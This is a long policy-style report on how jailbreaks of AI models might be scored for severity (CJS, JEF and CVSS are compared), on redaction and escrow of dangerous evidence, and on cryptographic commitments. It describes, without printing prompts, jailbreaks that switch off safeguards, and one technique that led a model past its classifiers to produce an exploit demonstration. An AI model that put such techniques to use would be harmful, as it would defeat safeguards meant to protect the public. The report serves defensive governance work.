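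Security teams commonly supplement severity scores with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaw and data on real attacks. The third version of EPSS let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work, according to Resilient Cyber. EPSS depends on a long record of which flaws attackers have exploited. Nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks, so a probability for a new one would be mostly a guess.

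Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. In the US agency CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, how much control an attacker would gain, and how much the flaw threatens the organisation's mission and the public's well-being. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from tracking the flaw to acting on it at once. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has now replaced CVSS with SSVC in its repair rules for federal agencies.

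SSVC suits the last of the four questions in a dispute, which is what response a finding justifies. Two organisations, such as a hospital and a games studio, can agree on every fact about a flaw and still reach different branches of the decision tree because they have different things to lose.

### Why a jailbreak needs a different scale

Suppose someone scores a jailbreak with CVSS 3.1. The attacker works over the network, the attack is simple, an ordinary account is enough and nobody else has to do anything. But the attacker steals no data from the developer's servers and doesn't damage them, so the jailbreak has no CVSS impact and its score is 0.

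The scorer might instead count getting past a safeguard as a small loss of integrity, worth 0.22. The impact is then 1.41, the exploitability is 2.84, and the score is 4.3. Every jailbreak with the same answers gets a 4.3, whether it unlocks a school chemistry lesson or a working cyberattack, because CVSS measures harm to the system with the flaw and a jailbreak mainly endangers other people. The bug bounty company Intigriti still recommends CVSS for many AI security findings but thinks safety findings need something more tailored.

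A pass-or-fail score would be no better, since every model would fail. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If jailbreaks will always exist, developers and governments have to decide which ones to worry about.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

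- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
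- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the rubric understates the danger, but may not lower it. The draft's examples of reasons to raise it are a single output that is alarming in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another.

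The stop at zero resembles the CVSS rule that a flaw with no impact scores 0. Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point means that the danger is several times greater, because adding points then multiplies dangers, just as adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers. A zero for breadth then leaves the danger unchanged rather than reducing it to zero. The weak point is how points on one axis are traded against points on another. A mediocre technique that everyone knows can score the same as an excellent one that nobody else has found, and a government might want to treat the two very differently.

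The scores look sensible at the extremes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in ordinary tutorials, is rated CJS-0. Most real disputes will fall between these.

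Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It makes no such specific promise for the middle of the scale, where a timetable would prevent more arguments.

A wider industry proposal followed in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic belongs to the forum, as do Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which helped with the July draft. Support from the forum would make it easier for companies to compare findings, but the Commerce Department would not have to accept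 a score the next time it considers an order.

### Log4Shell scored twice

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw just before the flaw became public scores high for capability gain. If the same jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

The CVSS score is 10.0 on both dates, because an unrepaired copy of the software is as easy to attack as it ever was. People need that score to decide which computers to repair, but to decide whether to withdraw a model, they need to know what attackers would lose without it. In the second case, attackers would lose nothing if the model were withdrawn.

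The example also shows why the draft leaves room for judgement. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, and if whoever discovered the technique had kept it confidential, it would also score 0 for discoverability. The total could look modest even though Log4Shell is one of the worst software flaws on record. An assessor could then raise the level, since the draft mentions a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

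### Scoring the Amazon finding

Nobody had this scale on 12 June, but applying it afterwards to what Anthropic, Katie Moussouris and officials have said about Amazon's report shows where they would disagree. The government has never published a score, so the right-hand column lists what an official could argue.

| Axis | Case for a low score | Case for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Much weaker models produced the same results | The technique reached at least part of Mythos's hacking ability |
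| Breadth | Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor | It worked on several flaws, in both public and newly written code |
| Ease of weaponization | Researchers did several steps by hand | The request itself was an ordinary one |
| Discoverability | Amazon kept its research private | Amazon found the technique within days of the release |

If Anthropic is right about the first row, the other three don't affect the rating. In its tests, even Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration, which means no capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. An official who wanted a different rating would have to argue that assessors should also score what the technique could achieve on harder problems, not only what Amazon's researchers got from it. The draft's criterion is how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which could support either reading.

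The official could also object to the baseline. Anthropic's outline of 30 June counts weaker AI models among existing tools, while the July draft lists scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Under either wording, Anthropic can count its own earlier models, so each model it releases lowers the score of a jailbreak in the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from an industry-wide approach. The choice in Anthropic's draft suits a company with several models on sale, though it is also sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one of them.

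Suppose the official wins the dispute over the first row, and the capability gain is 1. The other rows then count, and all of them are uncertain. The draft's weaponization row, for example, covers both the skill with AI models and the effort needed to produce a working attack. An ordinary request takes very little of that skill, but Amazon's researchers had to do part of the work themselves.

Moussouris's claim that nobody could properly fix the behaviour could even count against Anthropic, because assessors may raise the level of a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix. The draft doesn't specify who makes that judgement, or whether anyone can use it to raise a finding whose scoring has already stopped at zero.

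Anthropic published the scale with a list of what its classifiers should block, and the list only partly fits the company's account of the finding. Anthropic classes repairing already identified flaws as benign and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. On 30 June the company had described everything the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, yet the single exploit demonstration seems to belong in the category it means to block. A finding can be a real failure of the safeguards and still score CJS-0, because the scale measures what an attacker gains.

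Using the scale in June probably wouldn't have produced an agreed number. But it might have shown both sides, within an hour or so, that nearly everything depended on whether the technique worked on problems that weaker models fail, which somebody could have tested.

### Two scales without a baseline

Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, 0DIN, uses a different formula to rank jailbreaks. The one in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* simplifies to:

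JEF score = 2.5 × BV + 1.5 × BM + 3 × RT + 3 × FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1. BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT reflects how easily the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD reflects how closely the output matches the prohibited content. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes separate modules that measure how much prohibited content a model produces, on subjects as different as chemical threats and copyright violations.

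Suppose one jailbreak works on every model from all five vendors tested, on any subject, and gives complete answers, all of which are in the public library. It scores a perfect 10. Another jailbreak works on only one of ten models, from one of five vendors, but unlocks hacking ability that no other model has. Even with full marks for RT and FD, it scores only 6.65 (0.5 + 0.15 + 3 + 3). On Anthropic's scale, the first would be CJS-0 and the second could be critical.

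The JEF score's count of affected vendors suits a bounty programme, which is meant to reward people for techniques that many vendors need to know about. Two strangers can also make that count and get the same answer. But a high JEF score would be poor grounds for taking a model offline.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at the quality of answers. It gives zero to a refusal and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. The paper found that earlier methods exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, and that techniques which got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. A finder who reports only that the model complied may therefore have shown little about how severe the jailbreak is. The CJS draft addresses the same concern by rating the capability gain lower when an expert has to sort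 through unreliable output. StrongREJECT scores cannot show whether an answer was already available elsewhere.

### The developer as scorer

Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's private scoring system. It would prefer the work to move to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

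Anthropic had an unusually direct conflict of interest. It published a rule that, given its own test results, would assign a score of zero to the finding that had just shut down its product. The rule is a good one, and Anthropic did not invent the principle for the occasion, since it had argued on the night of the order that the jailbreak gave no meaningful uplift. But officials who already distrusted the company had no reason to be reassured. Amazon's part in drafting the rule eases the concern a little because Amazon had reported the finding, though it also sells access to Anthropic's models.

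Software vendors have always scored their own flaws, and the system survives because outsiders can rescore them. A CVSS score normally comes with the answers used to calculate it, so readers can dispute one answer without rejecting the rest. A developer could do the same for a jailbreak by publishing all four axis scores, with a sentence on the baseline it used. This information wouldn't help an attacker much. A finder who scored capability gain at 3 where the developer had put 0 could then say so in public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers now listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest the severity, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

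The rule against lowering a score gives less protection than it appears to, because a company that can choose the inputs can get a low result without overruling the total, and a zero on the first axis ends the process.

Two proposals differ on who should own such standards. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan by early 2027 to start a standards body without government oversight. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Those levels would rate models, not individual jailbreaks, but they could settle in advance how much protection a model like Mythos needs. The government would then own the scale, even though it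 was a party to the dispute in June.

### A score that depends on a secret

Discoverability is the oddest axis because people can change it without changing the model. A technique scores 0 while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score as soon as someone posts it online. A finder who feels ignored can therefore raise the finding's severity by publishing it, and a developer can keep the severity down by persuading the finder to stay quiet.

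Anthropic would presumably argue that discoverability changes the danger. A technique on a public forum is a greater threat today than one that two people know, and a company with ten reports should begin with the public one. That is a good argument for using discoverability to decide what is urgent, but a poor reason to include it in a measure of how serious the finding is. CVSS scores the two separately, with a base score for the flaw's lasting properties and an adjustment for whether exploits are circulating. A jailbreak scale could likewise report what the technique unlocks and how available it is as two results.

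Confidentiality on one side also gives little assurance that nobody else has the technique. Amazon's researchers needed only a couple of days, and other people were trying to break the same model. A better measure would be the cost of finding a jailbreak from scratch. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's promise to keep quiet, although it does depend on the testers' skill.

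### From cyber to biology

The scale has "cyber" in its name, and Anthropic offers it only for cybersecurity. People will still be tempted to use it for chemical and biological weapons, because developers face the same arguments about those and have no public scale for them.

Breadth would need rethinking first. In cybersecurity, a technique that works on many targets is worse than one that works on a single flaw. In biology, complete help with one dangerous pathogen could be worse than slight help with fifty, so it would be absurd to score that help 0 for breadth. Weaponization is also a problem because on the CJS scale it mainly reflects skill with AI models, which can often write and run the attack themselves. A person with a biological protocol still has to carry it out in a laboratory, and the studies CSIS cites suggest that help with planning may not amount to help with the bench work.

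The moving baseline is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Log4Shell's score falls to zero partly because defenders can use the scanners that detect it to find what they need to repair. When instructions for making a pathogen become widely available, attackers benefit but defenders may gain nothing. An assessor could still fairly conclude that one more model adds little, but a score of zero would then mean that the harm was already within reach, whereas for Log4Shell it means that the harm is mostly under control.

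Even within cybersecurity, the same score can describe very different situations. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. Both jailbreaks may use the same technique and have the same CJS level, but only the second model can do damage on its own. CVSS leaves each organisation to adjust scores for such differences, and in Resilient Cyber's experience most never do.

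## Redacted publication and escrowed evidence

Anyone challenging a severity score has to see the evidence behind it, which by then may be months old and held by one of the parties. Redaction and escrow are the two established ways to keep dangerous evidence available without publishing all of it. With redaction, the author publishes the finding but removes the dangerous parts. With escrow, the author deposits the full record with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. Redaction usually needs something like escrow as well, because some readers will have a good reason to see what was removed. In 2011 the US government tried to get two biology papers redacted before anyone had set up a way to give such readers the missing details.

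### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, lists 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths up to May 2012. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

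Two teams with US government funding found signs that H5N1 bird flu could spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory substitute for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*.

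US officials sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board had no legal authority over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Its members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they described the potential harm as being of an "unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

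The government endorsed the advice on 20 December 2011 and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government set up such a system. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers paused this kind of experiment to allow time for discussion. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

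### Why redaction failed

The World Health Organization brought 22 people, mainly flu researchers, to Geneva in February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security and tried to work out how restricted access would work. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, send the details securely to laboratories in many countries, and stop recipients from passing them on. The group could not see how to do this quickly. It concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because public health laboratories needed the information urgently, and it preferred full publication after a delay.

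Some participants objected that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the authors had removed. Butler also quotes Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert, who said restricting the papers would achieve little because many flu researchers had already seen them.

Redaction can still help despite these objections. One board member, David Franz, was worried about helping amateurs as well as terrorists, and an amateur would find the gaps harder to fill. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, adds that a paper gathers scattered information into one clear explanation, so its readers need less time and skill even if every piece was already public. But redaction would also have slowed down legitimate laboratories, many of them in countries where the virus was killing people. Those countries supplied virus samples under an international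 agreement that promised them a share of the benefits. If they thought the United States was withholding the results, they might stop sending samples.

The attempt at secrecy also created a legal problem that few of the scientists seem to have expected. Export-control laws restrict sharing information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if the researchers share it openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that when the two teams agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only after the US and Dutch governments had issued special licences. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

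Officials told the board at that meeting that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. Board member Michael Imperiale described this to the US public radio network NPR, in a report carried by WRVO. This left the board able to recommend publishing either everything or nothing.

### The vote, the export licence and the court case

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It reports that the minority thought Fouchier's virus seemed to be both,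 and called his data "immediately and directly enabling".

All 18 voting members could read the full manuscript, question its author and hear a classified briefing. They still disagreed about what the data showed, so giving an adjudicator the complete evidence may not settle how severe a finding is.

The lack of a sharing system was only one reason for the reversal. The authors had also clarified their results, and the board had seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, which made the papers look more useful for spotting dangerous strains. The majority might have voted the same way even with a working system, but the six dissenters would have had a compromise to propose. Both groups agreed that the government urgently needed to build such a system.

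The US government accepted the new advice in April (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*), and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier had to wait because the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Sending it without one risked up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He maintained that he didn't need a licence but applied anyway, and had received it by 27 April (CIDRAP News, 2012, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*). *Science* published the paper on 22 June, nine months after he announced the result in Malta.

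Fouchier's institution, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court over whether the government had the right to demand a licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research, and that researchers could not decide this for themselves. An appeal court set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding the question. It said that Fouchier had no legal interest left to pursue because he had applied for and received a licence, and that the lower court should never have taken the case.

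Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a scientist who objects to the requirement now has to sue before applying for a licence. Suing could delay publication by years. A scientist who complies in order to publish loses the chance to find out whether the government was entitled to require a licence.

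Gottron and Shea report that after the affair, *Nature*'s editors would not consider redacting key details or limiting access again, while *Science*'s editors wanted an international system for giving access to people with a need to know. Enemark proposes a permit that would let an author send the full paper to a list of named scientists. Under his proposal, the government would also send the paper to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, to show that it had nothing to hide. This would reassure other governments, but export controls are presumably meant to keep such information from some of them.

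### The 2025 arrangement with IBBIS

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper with a restricted-access system already in place. Microsoft researchers and colleagues had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that escaped detection by DNA-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order and screen the orders for hazards. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary page by the study's senior author, Eric Horvitz, the team worked with four of these companies to test their screening software and develop patches. The team kept the problem confidential until the patches were in wide use.

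The researchers still had to decide what to do with the data and code, which other scientists would need in order to check the study but an attacker might use to repeat it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted full openness and others restraint. They then placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

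IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Those it approves sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. The team gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and access permanently. IBBIS may release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation is supposed to take over if IBBIS closes.

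Most of this answers questions that the WHO meeting could not resolve. A holder, a committee and funding were in place before the paper came out, and *Science* had accepted the plan. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access.

The Microsoft study was also an easier case than H5N1. The companies that most needed the details already had them, because they had helped to write the patches. The other users were researchers who wanted to repeat or extend the study, and they could wait for a committee. In 2012, laboratories in many countries wanted the H5N1 details immediately. Microsoft described the IBBIS system at its launch, when nobody could know how long applications would take, how many the committee would refuse, or whether an approved user would leak something.

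IBBIS would also need changes before it could hold the evidence in a dispute. Its committee decides who may see the material, but not whether the study is right. A critic trying to show that the study was wrong would have to ask for help from an organisation close to its authors. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-authored the 2025 paper and a follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and the team whose data IBBIS holds provided the endowment. These ties are no reason to suspect the committee of bias, but a developer accused of shipping a dangerous model would object if its accuser had chosen and paid the holder. Both sides in a dispute should agree on the holder and share the cost.

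### Software escrow

Businesses have used escrow for software for decades. Suppose a hospital depends on a program from a small company. If the company goes bankrupt, the hospital will need the source code to keep the program running, but the company doesn't want to hand over its most valuable property while it is still in business. The company deposits the code with an escrow agent, under a contract listing the events that require the agent to release it to the hospital. If the hospital says one of these events has happened, the company usually has a short time to object, and an arbitrator or a court settles any disagreement.

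The release events are usually ones an outsider can check, such as a bankruptcy filing. An escrow for AI evidence needs similar release events. If the contract allowed the holder to open the file only when a jailbreak was "serious", the two sides would have to settle their dispute before anyone could look at the evidence. It would be better to open the file 15 days after the finder and the developer give different severity scores, or when a government proposes to restrict the model.

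Software customers have also learned to have deposits checked. A company may deposit old code or leave out a file the program needs to run, and the customer will discover this only when it is too late to ask for the right version. Escrow agents therefore offer, for a fee, to build the program from the deposited files. For a jailbreak, a tester both sides accept could run the deposited prompts on the deposited version of the model before the holder seals the file.

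### Terms for an escrow of AI evidence

No standard contract exists for this, but the two kinds of escrow suggest what one should contain.

| Term | Software escrow | IBBIS | A disputed AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Source code and build instructions | Data and code, in tiers | Prompts, transcripts, settings, and access to the exact model and safeguards |
| Who may open it | The customer | Scientists the committee approves | The adjudicator, and testers both sides accept |
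| Trigger | Bankruptcy or loss of support | A successful application | Scores still differ after a fixed period, or a government proposes a restriction |
| Control on use | A licence to maintain the program | A non-disclosure agreement | Supervised reading and a log that both sides can see |
| End | The contract ends | Release when the danger has passed | Destruction in stages, after the ruling and any appeal |

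The deposit has to be complete enough for someone to repeat the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reviewer needs to check different kinds of safety claim, including the set of prompts, the model version, the grading instructions and the reasons for the chosen danger threshold. In a dispute over a jailbreak, the finder should also deposit the transcripts of both failed and successful attempts, because otherwise nobody can calculate how often the technique works. Both sides should deposit their baseline tests. If the model looked things up online, the deposit should include a copy of what it found, since web pages change. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that people could repeat it.

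The developer's part of the deposit is harder, because no company will give a copy of its best model to a small non-profit. The developer could instead promise to keep the exact version available for testing, with the classifiers and settings that were active on the day of the report. That promise should bind the developer even after it repairs the flaw.

IBBIS's tiers would be useful within a single file that mixes dangerous, commercial and classified material. If the holder stores each kind separately, an expert on baselines can read the model's answers without learning how the classifier works, and neither side has an excuse to withhold the whole file.

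The access log should record who opened which part of the evidence, when, why and whether they took notes. Both sides should be able to read it so they can see what the adjudicator relied on. The H5N1 reviewers' paper copies were a crude version of this control. They were inconvenient, but readers had less material to leak once they returned their only copy.

The holder should not destroy everything as soon as the adjudicator rules, because the ruling may change. The biosecurity board changed its mind within months, after it received new information. The holder can destroy the dangerous parts at different times. It should destroy instructions for a pathogen first, once the time for an appeal has passed, because no repair makes them safe. It can keep the prompt until a tester confirms the repair. It should keep the ruling, the log and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file indefinitely, so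 that nobody can later misdescribe what the file contained.

An escrow like this could have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. If Amazon had deposited its report on 11 June, Anthropic would not have had to guess which document the government was relying on, and an expert acceptable to both sides could have read it instead of one chosen by Anthropic. The report would not have shown whether the technique worked on harder problems, but if Anthropic had also kept the original classifiers available, someone could have tested that after the models came back. This was apparently practical, since Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers examined both the old and the new safeguards.

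### The store as a target

A store of working jailbreaks and hazardous answers would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. It would be more useful to them than any single developer's records, because it would cover several companies' models. The holder can reduce the damage by storing files offline and keeping them no longer than necessary.

It can also encrypt each file and split the key. Suppose three organisations each hold a share, and any two shares open the file. If each organisation has a 5% chance per year of losing its share to a thief, and these thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is:

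3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

With a single key holder, the chance of theft would be 5%. Requiring all three shares would cut it to about 0.01%, but accidentally losing any one share would then lock the file forever. If each share also has a 5% chance of being lost, that would happen 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% when two shares are enough. Requiring two of the three shares is therefore the better choice here. The real risk is higher if the three organisations use the same software or contractor, and splitting the key does not protect a file while someone is reading it.

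### Retired models

Developers often retire models, and a jailbreak file is much less useful once nobody can run it. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which helps with questions about capability. But a dispute over safeguards also depends on the classifiers, hidden instructions and software around the model, which a company may change every week. Keeping all of it running is expensive, so an escrow contract should set an end date and give both sides notice to request final tests before then.

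### Courts, information requests and export rules

A holder must obey a court order even if it has signed a confidentiality agreement. Someone who sues a developer over a cyberattack could ask a judge to make the holder produce the file. The agreement can require the holder to warn both parties and ask the judge to restrict who reads the file, but the judge decides. A court can also order the holder to keep the file past its agreed destruction date. In 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

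Freedom-of-information law is mainly a problem if a government body has the evidence. In the United States, it covers records that federal agencies hold, so it generally doesn't apply to a private non-profit's files, but it may apply to a copy sent to an agency. The law exempts classified material and confidential business information. A university researcher's jailbreak prompt may be neither, so the most dangerous page in a file could have the weakest protection unless a statute specifically makes it confidential.

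Putting the store abroad, as with IBBIS in Geneva, would make it harder for an American court to reach, but the finder and the developer would probably still have their own copies at home. It could also raise the export-control problem that the flu researchers faced. Gottron and Shea explain that under US rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. Whether a particular jailbreak file is controlled would depend on its contents, and the parties should find out before they deposit it. Otherwise a British tester or a Swiss holder might need a licence to open the file, and the government issuing the licence could be a party to the dispute.

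## Proving a claim without revealing it

Escrow works only if both sides trust the holder, and it puts a copy of a dangerous file in one more place. Cryptography can sometimes avoid both problems by letting someone prove a fact about a file that never leaves their computer. The simplest method shows only that the file existed by a certain date. Other methods can show that a program has a security flaw, or that an agreed test gave a certain result, but they take much more computation and are easier to get wrong.

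### Commitments

A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string.

Someone who has found a jailbreak could commit to a report on it in four steps:

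1. The finder generates a long random number and attaches it to the report.
2. The finder hashes the two together and publishes the result.
3. Months later, the finder releases the report and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them again and check that the strings match.

The random number matters because people can guess short or predictable documents. Suppose a finder and a developer each want to commit to a severity level on Anthropic's five-level scale before seeing the other's. Without the random number, anyone could hash "CJS-0" through "CJS-4" and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number attached, they would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers was used. A jailbreak prompt is longer than a severity level, but someone who suspected it was a variation on a known prompt could still hash millions of variations.

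Carlini and colleagues published fingerprints, or hashes, as commitments to documents about Mythos Preview's unrepaired findings. These included attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography libraries, among others. The researchers promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They admitted in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what the files contain, since the files "could be empty".

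The public ledger that Garrity checked is a list of such commitments, which Anthropic (2026) says had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hash, including the software's name, the flaw's location, the severity ratings, a description and the steps to reproduce the problem. Anthropic normally releases this record when the embargo on a flaw ends, so that anyone can recompute the hash. The listed contents don't include a random number. That probably does no harm here, because a guesser would need the exact wording of a long technical description, but a ledger of short prompts would need a random number.

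The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than when the company computed or first listed the hash. A hash proves that someone had a file only from the time someone else can show they saw the hash. A finder can solve this by sending the hash to the other side, or to several news organisations, on the day they compute it. In the Fable 5 dispute, a hash sent to both Anthropic and the Treasury would have let them check whether they had the same report, without escrow.

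Someone can also commit to a hundred claims and reveal only the ones that turn out well. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger, so readers can count the entries it has withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before the embargo ends, readers never see the record behind it, so they can't tell whether it was a false alarm, a duplicate, or a sound finding that got a new hash because someone edited the details.

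Even when Anthropic opens a commitment on time, the hash shows only that the company had a description of a flaw. It doesn't show who found the flaw first, how severe it is, or whether it's real. VulnCheck found several entries where the maintainers seemed to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a commitment, readers have to wait for the evidence. A zero-knowledge proof convinces them immediately that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

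Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If Ana gets 20 in a row right, Ben has very good evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

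Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that someone can prove a claim without revealing the evidence, as long as a computer can check that evidence quickly. Many software flaws qualify, because a computer can check them by running the program on the attacker's input. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues built a tool that does this for real software (*Cheesecloth*, 2023). Both sides have the program, but only the person who found the flaw has the input that triggers it. The tool converts the program into an enormous set of equations that have a solution only if some input makes the program break a stated safety rule, such as a rule against writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. The two sides' computers then exchange messages until the sceptic's computer has confirmed that the finder knows a solution.

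They tested the tool on three old flaws that were already public.

| Program | Flaw | Program steps covered | Running time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a games console | Memory error | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Memory error | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | Leak of private data ("Heartbleed") | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

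These times come from a server with 128 processor cores. A day and a half is tolerable for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, though each new sceptic would need a separate exchange. The sceptic also learns a little about the flaw, such as its general type and the maximum number of steps needed to trigger it.

A proof like this would be most useful against a vendor that denies a flaw exists, because the finder could refute the denial publicly without revealing the details.

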